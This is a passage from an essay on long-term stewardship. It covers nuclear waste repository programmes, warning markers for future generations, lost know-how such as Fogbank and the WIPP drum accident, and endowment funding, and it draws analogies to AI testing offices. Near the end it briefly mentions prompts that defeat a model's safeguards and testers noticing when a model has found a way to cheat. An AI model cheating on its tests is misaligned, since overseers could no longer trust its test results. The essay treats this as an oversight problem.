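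| Spain | Public body | Looking for a site |
| Italy | Public body | Looking for a site for a temporary store |
| Belgium | Public body | Early planning |
| Netherlands | Public body | Early planning |

Every country in the table had adopted a stepwise, participatory approach, so that approach can't explain the difference between Finland and Italy. It may still be necessary, and the countries that abandoned top-down planning clearly thought so. To show that it helps, the study would need to include countries that had not adopted it, or measure how thoroughly each country had. Dekker and van Est acknowledge that effectiveness is hard to judge while nearly all the programmes are still under way.

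The slower countries show some ways a stepwise plan can fail. Germany wrote its search into law and set 2031 as the date for choosing a site, but had to abandon that date as too ambitious. The Dutch made the opposite mistake by scheduling the choice of a site for 2100, so far away that nobody had much reason to act, and the government is now revising the approach. The Netherlands had also adopted the principle that its decisions should be reversible, but had no mechanism for reversing them.

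People now in office don't have to do anything to meet a distant deadline, and an unrealistic deadline makes the programme look like a failure when it slips. The Finnish dates slipped too, but at any given time somebody in Finland had a specific task to finish, such as writing an application or completing a review. A planner could set an end date of 2100 without much harm if the first decision were due in 2028.

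Spain and Italy had the procedures, but their searches for a site stalled because political and public support kept shifting and people did not trust the institutions in charge. Political parties in Spain and Germany also used the issue of nuclear waste to attack one another. Britain lost time because the geology of a possible site was unsuitable, which no institutional design could have prevented.

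Germany's programme did partly recover. Like Switzerland and Britain, Germany restarted its search with no region excluded or favoured in advance. When a regular review showed that public involvement was flagging, the country set up a permanent forum to sustain it. Germany still could not keep to the 2031 date, but its process included a way to find and respond to problems, which the American law of 1987 did not.

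### Which explanation fits best?

The table suggests that who leads the work matters. All three countries where industry leads or shares the lead had chosen a site by 2025, compared with one of the seven where a public body leads. If the four countries with chosen sites were picked at random from the ten, they would include all three of these only one time in thirty. Canada, where the nuclear utilities founded the waste organisation, also fits the pattern. It has made progress with a repository in Ontario after a 14-year consent-based search.

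Funding and control may explain why the American programme was easier to stop than the Finnish one. A new Finnish government can refuse Posiva a licence, but it can't stop the project simply by leaving it out of the state budget, because Posiva's owners fund it each year. The American project belonged to a department whose head the president appoints and whose money Congress votes each year. The Obama administration stopped the work without persuading Congress to repeal anything.

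Still, ten countries are too few to separate this explanation from others that fit the same pattern. Governments may be willing to leave waste to the nuclear industry mainly where people already trust it. According to Dekker and van Est, Finland managed with little public participation because trust in the industry was high and communities could volunteer. If so, a private company modelled on Posiva might face the same protests in a country without that trust.

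The arrangement also suits waste better than it would suit AI. Reactor owners want to be rid of their spent fuel, so finishing the repository serves both them and the public. An AI developer that ran its own safety tests would often gain from a lenient result. The Finnish model's separate regulator would be easier to copy for AI, provided it could delay a release as STUK delayed the repository.

Ialenti wants the United States to move its waste programme out of the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy, whose main job is to promote reactors. A separate organisation would have a narrow task, protected funding and leaders who did not change with each election. Congress considered a similar bill in 2024, but it did not get out of committee. The European record only partly supports this proposal. Seven countries have public waste bodies independent of the producers, and six of them still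 had no site in 2025. Separation might protect an American programme from changes in nuclear policy, but it would not by itself produce a willing host, and Congress would still have to lift the ban on other sites.

Trust explains some of what programme design can't. It was low in Nevada, Spain and Italy, and high in Finland. But trust is hard to treat as a separate cause, because it depends partly on how a programme is run. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, spent years meeting local councils and residents. Sweden's programme met protests before it made progress, which would be hard to explain if a country's level of trust were fixed. The American record has probably reduced trust, since communities that have watched four administrations change the plan have good reason to doubt the next one.

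Country size is a weaker explanation. A small country like Finland may reach agreement faster, because it is easier to arrange meetings between a regulator and a few municipal councils than to negotiate with fifty states. But size doesn't seem to prevent agreement. France, which has more people than Sweden or Belgium, has chosen a site, and so has Canada, a large federation with strong provinces. Belgium has only slightly more people than Sweden and is still at the planning stage.

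Familiarity with nuclear power may be a better explanation, though the comparisons tend to overlook it. Eurajoki and Forsmark both had reactors before they had repositories, so many residents knew the industry as an employer. Nevada has never had a commercial reactor, and its experience of nuclear technology came largely from weapons tests. The campus negotiations may offer a small test of this explanation, because Tennessee has several commercial reactors while Utah and Oklahoma have none.

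The United States also has a more successful programme. In 2003 the Energy Department set up an Office of Legacy Management to look after former weapons sites once clean-up ended. It monitors the sites, maintains the barriers and keeps the records. Because it does no clean-up itself, aftercare is its main business. The office survived the changes of president in 2009, 2017 and 2021, while new administrations kept reversing policy on spent fuel. Both programmes were in the same country and department and had the same level of public trust, so none of these factors can explain why only one lasted.

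The office had an easier task, however. It never had to persuade a community to accept new waste, because the contamination was already there, and no senator could win votes by closing the office. It depends on yearly appropriations, as Yucca Mountain did, so its survival suggests that annual funding is less dangerous for work that nobody has a strong reason to oppose. Its survival doesn't show that it does the work well, and two decades is a short trial for sites that will need care for centuries.

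European law makes the producers of nuclear waste responsible for the cost of disposal, and American electricity users paid a fee for the same purpose until a court halted it in 2013. The principle is much the same, but the two systems differ more in who pays for delay. American power companies sued the government for missing the 1998 deadline, and taxpayers have reimbursed them $12.2 billion for storing the fuel themselves. The Energy Department estimates that the remaining bill could reach $44 billion. Ialenti argues that these payments have made the stalemate comfortable for some in the industry, who are paid to keep the waste where it is and avoid a public fight over moving it.

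The payments are fairly easy for politicians to accept too, because Congress does not have to vote on them, whereas it would have to vote to restart or replace Yucca Mountain. The money comes from a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government. That account paid out $1.1 billion for spent fuel in the 2025 financial year.

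## How can people centuries from now be told what they must know?

Posiva expects to seal Finland's repository in the 2120s. One remaining danger is that somebody will drill into it without knowing what is there. Planners in several countries have worked on this problem for about fifty years. They first looked for ways to frighten away people in the distant future, but most now prefer records and customs that each generation explains to the next.

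### The atomic priesthood

*Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), traces the discussion back to 1972, when the nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg warned that nuclear power would need more vigilant and longer-lived institutions than people were used to. He imagined a "priesthood" to guard nuclear material. In 1981 the US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force, a multidisciplinary panel, to look for ways to stop people from accidentally breaking into a waste repository.

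One of the task force's consultants, the linguist Thomas Sebeok, took up Weinberg's word. In a 1984 report, he proposed that most people should inherit legends and rituals, a "false trail" that would make them avoid the site out of superstition. Only an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, experts in radiation sickness, anthropologists, linguists and other specialists would know the truth, and its members would choose their own successors.

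The plan would deceive almost everyone it was meant to protect. The NEA, by contrast, holds that later generations have a right to information about hazards in their environment, and it advises against methods that merely scare or patronise people. Secrecy would also remove the outside pressure that La Porte and Keller thought an institution needs to keep its promises. If the priests forgot the truth, or used it to gain power, nobody else would know enough to object.

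Superstition is probably a weak barrier too. Fear of the gods did not keep people out of the pyramids. Ola Wikander, a scholar of ancient languages whom the NEA cites, suggests that later people may see fear of radiation as an equally outdated belief. If the priesthood died out, the legend might survive with nobody to explain it, and a sceptical generation might dig just to prove it false.

Sebeok also proposed a relay, which the NEA found more useful. Each generation would plan no more than three generations ahead and ask its successors to update the message. If a generation lasts 30 years, the message would need more than 100 updates over 10,000 years, but nobody would have to understand a version much more than a century old. Sebeok wanted people to pass the message on both in writing and by word of mouth, so that one form could survive if the other was lost.

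When a German journal asked how to communicate across 10,000 years, the philosophers Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri suggested breeding cats that change colour near radiation, and spreading songs and stories that told people to leave if their cat changed. The article appeared only in German and was almost forgotten until a New York radio reporter came across the idea, which has since inspired a documentary, a song and a line of T-shirts. Nobody has produced such a cat, but many people now know about the problem because people enjoyed repeating the story.

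### The 1993 marker panels

The Energy Department's next attempt concerned a real site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories, which did the work, started by asking who might live nearby over the next 10,000 years. No experiment, observation or model could settle that question, so Sandia relied on expert judgement. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how four teams of four experts imagined possible societies over that period.

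*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) presents the proposals of a second panel, which used these scenarios to design markers. Sandia National Laboratories asked the panel for a marking system that would last 10,000 years and an estimate of how well it would work against different kinds of intrusion. The panel split into two teams. Team A included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searched for intelligent life on other planets.

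Team A wanted the whole site to feel threatening. Its best-known design, Michael Brill's "Landscape of Thorns", would cover the ground with giant spikes sticking out in odd directions. The team hoped that visitors from any culture would sense danger even if they could not read the inscriptions. The team summed up the intended feeling in phrases such as "This place is not a place of honor". Team B, whose members included the astronomer Frank Drake and the artist Jon Lomberg, relied more on pictures that visitors could follow as a story.

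The panel's messages had four levels of detail. The simplest conveyed only that people had made something there, and the second added that it was dangerous. The third briefly explained what was buried, who buried it, when and why. The fourth gave a full technical account, with diagrams and maps. Visitors who understood only the simplest message would still learn something.

Both teams' work fed into seven principles, which Trauth lists in the report's abstract. The site must have markers, and their messages must be truthful and informative. The marker system should have several components, means of communication and levels of complexity. Its builders should choose materials with little recycling value, presumably so that nobody takes them. Countries should work together to keep track of the location and contents of all repositories.

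Some of the designs fit the second principle poorly. A field of spikes is meant to repel people before they have learned anything, and it could just as easily attract them. Its meaning might also change, so that spikes that suggest danger today could suggest a temple or a tomb to someone in the year 7000. Scientific American points out that a skull and crossbones can stand for poison, death, rebirth or pirates, depending on who is looking at it.

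The panel's recommendations also led to an argument about money. Team A wanted a "very large investment" in marking the entire site, and the Energy Department's later budget estimate for markers and records was correspondingly high. American members of the NEA programme questioned whether it was fair to spend a definite sum now to prevent a cost that later generations might never face. Calculating the benefit can't settle this, because the panel's estimates of how well the markers would work were informed guesses. The markers have not been built yet, because WIPP is still taking waste.

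### The case for leaving no sign

Finland's Posiva would rather not mark its repository. Its communications manager, Pasi Tuohimaa, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "the plan is that there will be no sign" and that nobody would know the repository was there.

There are good arguments for this. The fuel will lie hundreds of metres down, in rock that offers a miner little reason to dig. A monument could make the place interesting, and a warning that people misread could be worse than none. Nor does the repository's safety depend on anyone remembering it. In all twelve countries whose rules the NEA compared, a developer must show that the repository will stay safe even if every record disappears. (Finland was not among the twelve.)

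The NEA nevertheless rejects forgetting as a strategy. It argues that no one can order later generations to forget something, and that people who don't know about a repository can't make decisions about it. Governments also have to keep track of material that could be used in weapons. The NEA adds that people may drill even into ordinary rock, since the waste agencies themselves have drilled deep into it to look for repository sites.

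Its main example of deliberate forgetting going wrong is Hanford, the former plutonium works in Washington state. Between 1945 and 1975, workers there buried radioactive waste in a place that seemed remote and left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention. Plants grew back over it. Crews excavating for other reasons later dug into it, and the surviving records were inadequate. This is strong evidence against hiding waste in shallow ground, but a repository several hundred metres down would be much harder to hit by accident. Depth is still not complete protection, since French engineers drilled a well more than 500 metres deep in Paris in 1841, half a century before anyone discovered radioactivity.

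The two positions are closer than they sound, because Posiva must still keep essential data for the Finnish state. The Swiss waste organisation's article *Long-term marking* (Nagra) also says that a deep repository does not need markers to be safe, but Swiss law requires them anyway. The main risk in the Finnish approach is that the archive becomes the only warning. If the state loses it, a driller will find nothing on the surface to prompt a search.

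### The Nuclear Energy Agency's programme

The NEA's programme on the subject ran from 2011 to 2018 and included waste agencies, regulators and archivists from 14 countries. It first collected more than 200 publications and found that most dealt with either running a repository today or the very distant future. Few covered the period in between, when the repository has closed but people are still watching it. The NEA considers this a serious gap, because a message that gets lost within a century or two will not reach anyone in 10,000 years. Those first decades and centuries are also the most useful period to compare with AI oversight.

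To find out how memory fails, the programme studied 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States where people had forgotten what was buried or had lost the details. Organisations had kept poor records or only one copy, or had run out of money. Staff had retired or changed jobs, and some people had destroyed records to avoid prosecution or embarrassment. Decay and technical failure were the least important causes. The loss often took only decades. Since the researchers chose sites where memory had already failed, the study can't show how often this happens. At many sites nobody had tried to preserve the information, so a serious effort might do much better.

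The programme concluded that no single method would be enough, and described 35, including archives, markers, time capsules, school lessons, land-use controls and international inventories. Each has different weaknesses. A stone marker may outlast a government but has room for only a few words, while an archive can hold far more but needs someone to look after it. The NEA therefore wants the methods to refer to one another, so that someone who finds a marker learns that there is a file and can use it to find the archive.

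The NEA also wants copies kept at the local, national and international levels, which would help if one hostile or bankrupt government neglected its archive, regulator and schools. This precaution is sensible, but nobody has tested how much protection all 35 methods would give compared with a few well-chosen ones.

The NEA also distinguishes two ways of sending a message. In "mediated" transmission, each generation passes the message on and can translate or correct it. Archivists and teachers do this, as do the builders in Japan who replace the Ise shrine with an identical one every few decades, which preserves both the building and the skills. In "non-mediated" transmission, a message goes directly from its author to a reader far in the future, as with a buried tablet or a monument.

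Mediated messages stay easier to understand, but they stop if one generation loses interest. Non-mediated messages can survive long neglect, but their writers have to guess what the reader will know. The NEA recommends using both, an idea it took partly from a Nordic study published in 1993. The Osaka Castle time capsules combine the two approaches. In 1970 their makers buried two identical capsules, one to stay closed for up to 5,000 years and the other for people to open in 2000 and every hundred years after that. Each opening gives people a chance to repair the contents and reminds them that the other capsule exists.

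### What the documents contain

A repository is likely to generate more than 10,000 records, far too many for a stranger to search, so the programme designed two smaller collections.

A key information file is a document of about 40 pages for readers with no specialist knowledge. The NEA's *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) gives it a standard structure. The file explains why the repository exists, where it is, how its containers and tunnels are designed, what waste it holds and why the builders believed it was safe. It then gives the location of the detailed records and ends with a list of similar repositories around the world, so a person who found one file could learn about the other sites. Libraries, town halls and international agencies would keep copies in several languages.

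A set of essential records is much more detailed. The NEA's *Compiling a Set of Essential Records for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) describes it as a selection of original records that people would need to understand how the repository works and make decisions about it. To choose them, the programme imagined what people in the future might want to do. They might want to repeat the safety assessment with their own methods, find out who had made a decision and why, or remove something from the repository, perhaps the copper from the canisters rather than the waste.

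The file tells readers that the repository exists and where to look next, while the records should let an expert check its safety. Future readers will need both, because a villager could do little with a geological model and an engineer could not plan a safe excavation from a 40-page summary.

Sweden has gone further than most countries in trying both ideas. According to SKB's *Preservation of information*, the company tested the selection method in 2022 on records of the geology for its spent-fuel repository. The method worked as a general guide but needed adapting for each subject. In autumn 2025 SKB began applying the method to its older repository for short-lived waste.

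The English version of a file telling future generations about the spent-fuel repository at Forsmark is finished. Thomas Keating and Anna Storm of Linköping University spent three years on it, with funding from SKB, and consulted experts and members of the public, young and old. The 42-page illustrated document has a summary, a section of critical information and instructions for the future. Its cover carries a coded message because the researchers wanted readers to enjoy the file enough to share it (Linköping University, 2025). The plan is for Sweden's National Archives to keep a copy, and an Austrian project will print another on ceramic tablets and store them in a salt mine.

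### When one person retires

The file carries Sweden's message to readers 100,000 years from now. Keating and Storm want somebody to update it every ten years, but nobody has been assigned to do so, including in 2035. SKB has said that it is willing to help but is not formally responsible. The company does not expect to exist after it finishes the repository, so it could not do the work indefinitely.

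While writing the file, the two researchers also found that the programmes meant to preserve this memory were surprisingly fragile. In The Conversation's *100,000 years and counting*, they report that more than once in recent years, one person retiring from a nuclear organisation had halted a whole programme or caused its knowledge to be lost. According to Linköping University, work has also stopped after a death, and very few people in the nuclear industry work on the subject.

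Keating and Storm do not name the programmes, so outsiders can't check how much was lost or whether anyone later recovered it. They also argue for more research funding, which gives them a reason to stress the problem. But their account is plausible, because an organisation that employs one specialist on a subject has nobody to take over when that person leaves.

The NEA programme coped better with a similar loss. Abraham Van Luik of the US Energy Department, who was writing the draft file for WIPP, died in July 2016, before the programme had finished its report. Colleagues from other countries who knew the work published an overview of the draft in 2019. That doesn't guarantee that anyone at WIPP will continue the file, but the programme did not end with his death. Losing know-how is also a problem for working organisations of every kind.

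### Messages that survive and messages that people obey

A message from the past has to survive, and then somebody has to understand it and decide to act on it. Engineers have made good progress on survival. Permanent paper should last 600 to 1,000 years, and the French waste agency Andra helped develop a sapphire disk that may last up to a million years. But the disk's makers still faced harder questions, such as which languages to use and whether anyone would understand the pictures.

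Sometimes people stop understanding a record within a single career. When a Hungarian waste facility needed to renew its licence, its staff still had data from earlier investigations, but they could not tell which measurements were original, how the rest had been processed or which figures earlier safety assessments had used. They had to repeat some of the sampling. An AI testing office could easily make the same mistake. A model's test score from 2026 will mean little in 2046 unless the office also keeps the questions, the exact version of the model and a list of the tools the model was allowed to use.

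All twelve countries in the NEA's comparison require organisations to preserve records, but none has a rule about preserving the ability to understand them.

Whether people obey old warnings is harder to study, because few warnings are ever clearly tested. Japan's tsunami stones are an exception. People put them up along the coast, mostly in the north-east, to commemorate past disasters and tell later generations how to avoid the next one. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami showed which communities had followed that advice.

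A tsunami devastated the village of Aneyoshi in 1896, and the survivors rebuilt it in the same place. After another struck in 1933, the villagers moved uphill and put up a stone below the new village, inscribed with a warning to their descendants not to build homes any lower. The village escaped the tsunamis of 1960 and 2011, and people credit the stone. In many other places, according to media reports that the NEA collected, residents ignored such stones or did not know about them. Those stones survived, and presumably some of the people who ignored them understood them, but they did not keep people from building near the sea.

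The NEA found that where the stones succeeded, people also passed on the warning in other ways. Schools taught children about the stones and about what a tsunami does, and communities held commemorations and told stories. Place names such as "Valley of Survivors" kept tsunamis in everyday conversation. Seeing a stone seems to have prompted people to tell the stories, which in turn gave others a reason to read the stone.

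The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has counted how many stones people heeded or compared similar villages with and without lessons and ceremonies. Aneyoshi may also have had an easier task than some of its neighbours. Its houses were already on high ground when the stone went up, so residents could obey it by staying where they were. A community with homes and businesses by the water would have had to give them up.

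Memory alone was not enough even in Aneyoshi. People rebuilt by the sea after the 1896 tsunami, although they had just seen what it could do, and moved only after a second disaster. When the stone's warning worked in 2011, only 78 years had passed since the 1933 tsunami, so some older residents could have heard about it from survivors. The stone is good evidence that a warning can work for several decades, but little evidence that one can work for 10,000 years.

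Each new tsunami reminds people why the stones are there, but a waste repository that works as planned provides no such reminder. AI overseers may face the same difficulty. If an overseer prevents accidents for thirty years, the people funding it by then may wonder why it is still needed.

The NEA would still consider the Forsmark file a success if later people read it, understood the danger and decided to open the repository anyway, with proper precautions. Tsunami stones have a simpler purpose. After the 2011 disaster, Japan's guild of stonemasons led an effort to put up new ones, without waiting for the authorities.

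## How does a working organisation lose its know-how, and what preserves it?

The stonemasons could put up new tsunami stones because they still practised their trade. Much of a skill like theirs is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and which documents do not fully capture. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. An archive can keep explicit knowledge, the part that people can put into words or symbols, for centuries if enough copies exist. But a skill can die out within a lifetime if the people who have it stop practising and train nobody.

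People sometimes recover a lost skill. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned how Stone Age toolmakers shaped flint. They had no instructions, so they had to experiment, and they can't be sure that their technique is the original one. MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* that relearning a lost skill may be no easier than learning it was the first time.

### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

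MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons, which most experts thought nobody could ever forget how to build. Although the basic design of an atomic bomb has been public for decades, they argued that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented" if design work stopped for long enough, perhaps about two generations, and the last designers trained no successors. A later government could still build the weapons, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

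Their first evidence was the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, whose founders badly underestimated the engineering needed to build a bomb. By April 1943 physicists understood the bomb well enough for one of them to explain the idea to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on the extra job of purifying plutonium.

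MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement built up by seeing how their designs performed in nuclear tests, and many dreaded having to depend on computer simulations instead. The third kind of evidence came from the Soviet and British programmes, which both began by trying to reproduce an American design and ended up reinventing a good deal of it.

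The growth of Los Alamos is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people there were doing the job for the first time and later builders could read some of what they learned. The designers' own view is also weak evidence, since they had an obvious reason to think their judgement indispensable. The Soviet and British efforts to copy the bomb are more persuasive, because neither country could simply follow the American design, even though Soviet scientists had detailed espionage reports and some of the British had worked at Los Alamos.

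Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a contrary case. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but nobody built it. The experiment therefore shows that newcomers can do the design work on paper, but it didn't test whether they could make the parts.

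MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that later builders would know the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. Those builders could also borrow skills from civil nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might find an easier route to a crude bomb. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992, yet its laboratories have continued to certify its weapons. That suggests simulation can replace more of the designers' judgement than MacKenzie and Spinardi feared, although only a test could fully settle the matter.

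A more modest claim seems right, that losing tacit knowledge would make a return to nuclear weapons slower and more expensive. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats this loss as one part of taking a weapons complex apart, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. The same delay would be unwelcome to a government that had closed an inspectorate and then wanted it back.

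### Fogbank

The United States has had to recover lost know-how of this kind to make Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 submarine warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank around 1989, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

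NNSA anticipated the problem and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough for two years of practice, relearn the process at a small surviving pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, started a year late, which halved the time for practice. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because NNSA had moved the money to other warheads. When the work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques made a large difference to quality.

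The agency had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to a substitute. The remaining $24 million kept the assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

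According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, one of the ingredients had always contained an impurity that the old purification process left behind. A later step in production depended on that impurity, but nobody had known this, so nobody had measured or controlled it. The modern plant purified the ingredient more thoroughly and so made worse Fogbank. Once the new team understood this, it added the impurity back and monitored the amount.

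Better records would therefore not have been enough, since the original workers could not have written down or taught something they had never noticed. They could make good Fogbank only because they kept using the same process and materials.

In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe and said it had faced the normal difficulties of building a production line from scratch. It conceded that retirements had made the job harder, and described the new material as at least as good as the old. The Center, which campaigns for arms reduction, read the audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise.

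The auditors partly agreed, since they thought NNSA might have avoided the delay by carrying out its own plan for relearning the process. But the agency needed that plan only because the people and the plant were gone. Good management could have made the loss easier to repair.

### The wrong cat litter

An organisation can also lose a safety practice while it is fully staffed and working every day. On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. According to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015), 21 people tested positive for low levels of internal contamination, and monitors found traces of plutonium and americium outside the site.

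The drum came from Los Alamos, where workers were repacking old waste that contained nitrate salts. Nitrates help other materials burn, so specialists had recommended mixing the salts with a mineral absorbent, which can't burn. The laboratory's revised written procedure called for an organic absorbent instead, and the packers used a wheat-based cat litter. In 2015, the accident board concluded in its final report that the mixture had heated itself until the drum burst. The board thought a rigorous review of the procedure would have prevented this.

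The packers followed their instructions. No tacit knowledge had been lost, since the chemistry was in textbooks and in the specialists' advice. But the people who revised and approved the procedure apparently did not know why the type of absorbent mattered, and different cat litters look much alike. An AI testing office could make a similar mistake if somebody shortened a test to save money without knowing why a colleague had made it long.

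The repository had also become less able to contain an accident. In its first report, the board found that the release above ground was preventable too. Some air had leaked past the filters, and managers had let maintenance and other safety programmes deteriorate. The repository had operated since 1999 without a release, so in fifteen years the staff had not seen what this neglect could lead to. It did not resume burying waste until January 2017.

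### Turnover and forgetting

Staff losses compound over the years, as an institution's yearly risk of closure does. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, 33% of the original staff remain after five years and 11% after ten. That rate is well above the recent British average but below the rates the Treasury and the Cabinet Office once had.

These averages can hide a more serious loss. Suppose only three people in an office of a hundred know how to do an essential job, and nobody trains a replacement when one leaves. The last two columns give the chance that all three have left.

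| Yearly turnover | Original staff left after 5 years | After 10 years | All three specialists gone after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 7% | 28% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 30% | 71% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 58% | 92% |

The office may have a hundred people throughout, so a loss of know-how would not show in its headcount. The risk of losing real specialists is probably higher than the table suggests, because other employers want them and may hire a whole team at once.

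One person in the wrong job can have a similar effect. While NNSA was refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the Air Force relied on a single project officer to review the testing. GAO reported that the officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The Air Force did not object that tests were missing until NNSA had finished most of the programme and was preparing for full production.

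Economists have tried to measure how fast organisations forget. An ordinary learning curve assumes that each ship or aircraft a factory builds makes the next one cheaper, and that this experience lasts forever. Studies of forgetting let the experience fade. If *K* is the stock of experience and *q* is the number of units built, then

*K*(this month) = *λK*(last month) + *q*(last month)

where *λ* is the share of experience that survives each month. Researchers look for the value of *λ* that best explains how many hours of labour each unit took.

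Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard retained about 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped production would lose half its experience in about ten weeks and have only 3% left after a year. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found a slower loss in the production of Lockheed's TriStar airliner, with estimated monthly retention of about 96%. That rate would leave 61% after a year and half after about seventeen months.

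Both figures describe how much of the efficiency gain disappeared, not whether workers forgot how to build a ship or an aircraft. They are uncertain because Peter Thompson later re-examined the Liberty ships and found much less forgetting, and at least one study of another manufacturer found none. Applying any of these rates to an inspectorate would be guesswork.

The shipyard study also found no connection between hiring or firing and productivity, which is evidence against blaming forgetting on turnover alone. Perhaps so much of the knowledge was in the yards' tools and routines that individual workers mattered less. Total departures may also have been the wrong thing to count, if most of the damage came from losing a few foremen.

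### Testing the remedies

Overlapping appointments are the simplest protection. A departing expert stays until a successor can do the job, or the office always keeps several people who can do it. If the three specialists in the earlier example still had 20% annual turnover, but the office trained a replacement within a year whenever one left, it would lose the skill only if all three left in the same year. The chance of that is 0.8% a year, or about 8% over a decade, compared with 71% if nobody trains replacements. These figures are calculated rather than drawn from real offices, and they don't hold if a budget cut removes all three specialists together. Overlap also means paying two people for one post, which a hiring freeze usually rules out.

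Apprenticeship has the strongest case in theory, because tacit knowledge passes mostly from person to person. In a preface to La Porte's Los Alamos report, Bruce Matthews, head of the plutonium division, listed formal mentoring first among hopes for the division's future. Matthews also admitted that the laboratory had paid too little attention to the long term. The British bomb programme suggests that even first-hand experience teaches only part of the job. An apprentice also learns the master's mistakes, and would have learned to make Fogbank without knowing about the impurity.

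Regular exercises have more direct support. If experience fades without production, practice should slow the loss. Posiva's full rehearsal in Finland also revealed faults before any fuel arrived. Exercises are most useful for events staff rarely see. Investigators at the New Mexico repository found that staff had been slow to recognise and respond to the release. But an exercise tests only what its designers thought of, and a team that does well in drills may still handle a real emergency badly.

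Writing down the reason for a rule takes little effort, and it might have saved the drum. If the procedure had explained that the absorbent must be a mineral because nitrates can ignite organic material, an editor would have been less likely to change it. Written reasons also help people discard old rules. NNSA tested the B61 against a requirement from the 1960s, for conditions that the military no longer expected, and spent time and money on a new material to meet it. The military took two years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary, then another two to change it. If the requirement had included its original reason and a review date, somebody might have asked sooner whether it was still needed.

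Some organisations repeat old work to find out whether they still understand it. During the pandemic, the physicist Mark Chadwick led colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in new research on the experiments of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. They wrote 46 papers, 23 of them public. Nobody seems to have measured whether the younger scientists became better at their jobs. Fogbank is stronger evidence that rebuilding works, because the new team came to understand the material better than its inventors had. Rebuilding it while some of the inventors were still working would have been cheaper.

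### What to let go

Trying to preserve all know-how would be a mistake in a field that changes quickly. Benkard found that only some of a manufacturer's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. Staff who hold on to the rest may spend time on skills nobody needs, or trust old methods for too long.

NNSA recently replaced an old skill instead of reviving it. *What is Electrorefining?* (2026) reports that the agency has regained the ability to purify uranium for weapons with a safer, more efficient electrical process. This was reasonable because the agency needed pure uranium and could test its purity, whatever method produced it. The Navy, by contrast, wanted the original Fogbank because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 computer models were not good enough to show that a substitute would behave identically.

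The same distinction is useful for AI testing. A prompt that defeated the safeguards of a 2026 model may be worthless two years later, and so may a set of questions that every new model answers correctly. A new tester can learn the current tools from colleagues or manuals, and an office has little reason to preserve expertise in the old ones. It needs to keep an old test working only if it wants to compare new models with earlier ones.

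Other knowledge should last longer. Testers learn how to notice that a model has found a way to cheat, which of a developer's explanations need checking, how a past incident went unnoticed, and why the office set a limit where it did. Much of this is tacit, and a handover file is likely to leave it out because an experienced tester no longer thinks to explain it. A successor could learn more of it by working through a few old investigations with that tester, including some that the office got wrong.

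## How can money be secured for generations and kept to its purpose?

Most ways of keeping know-how, including overlapping appointments, cost money. A steward can ask for that money every year, or its founders can set up an endowment large enough for its returns to pay for the work. Universities have relied on endowments for centuries, and the Crop Trust uses one to support seed collections.

### How much capital a permanent budget needs

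Suppose an endowment with capital *C* earns a return *r* above inflation each year. At the end of the first year it pays a budget *B*, and after that the steward's costs rise at a rate *g* above inflation. The capital has to grow as fast as the costs, or the fund will eventually fall behind. Each year's return must therefore cover both the budget and the growth:

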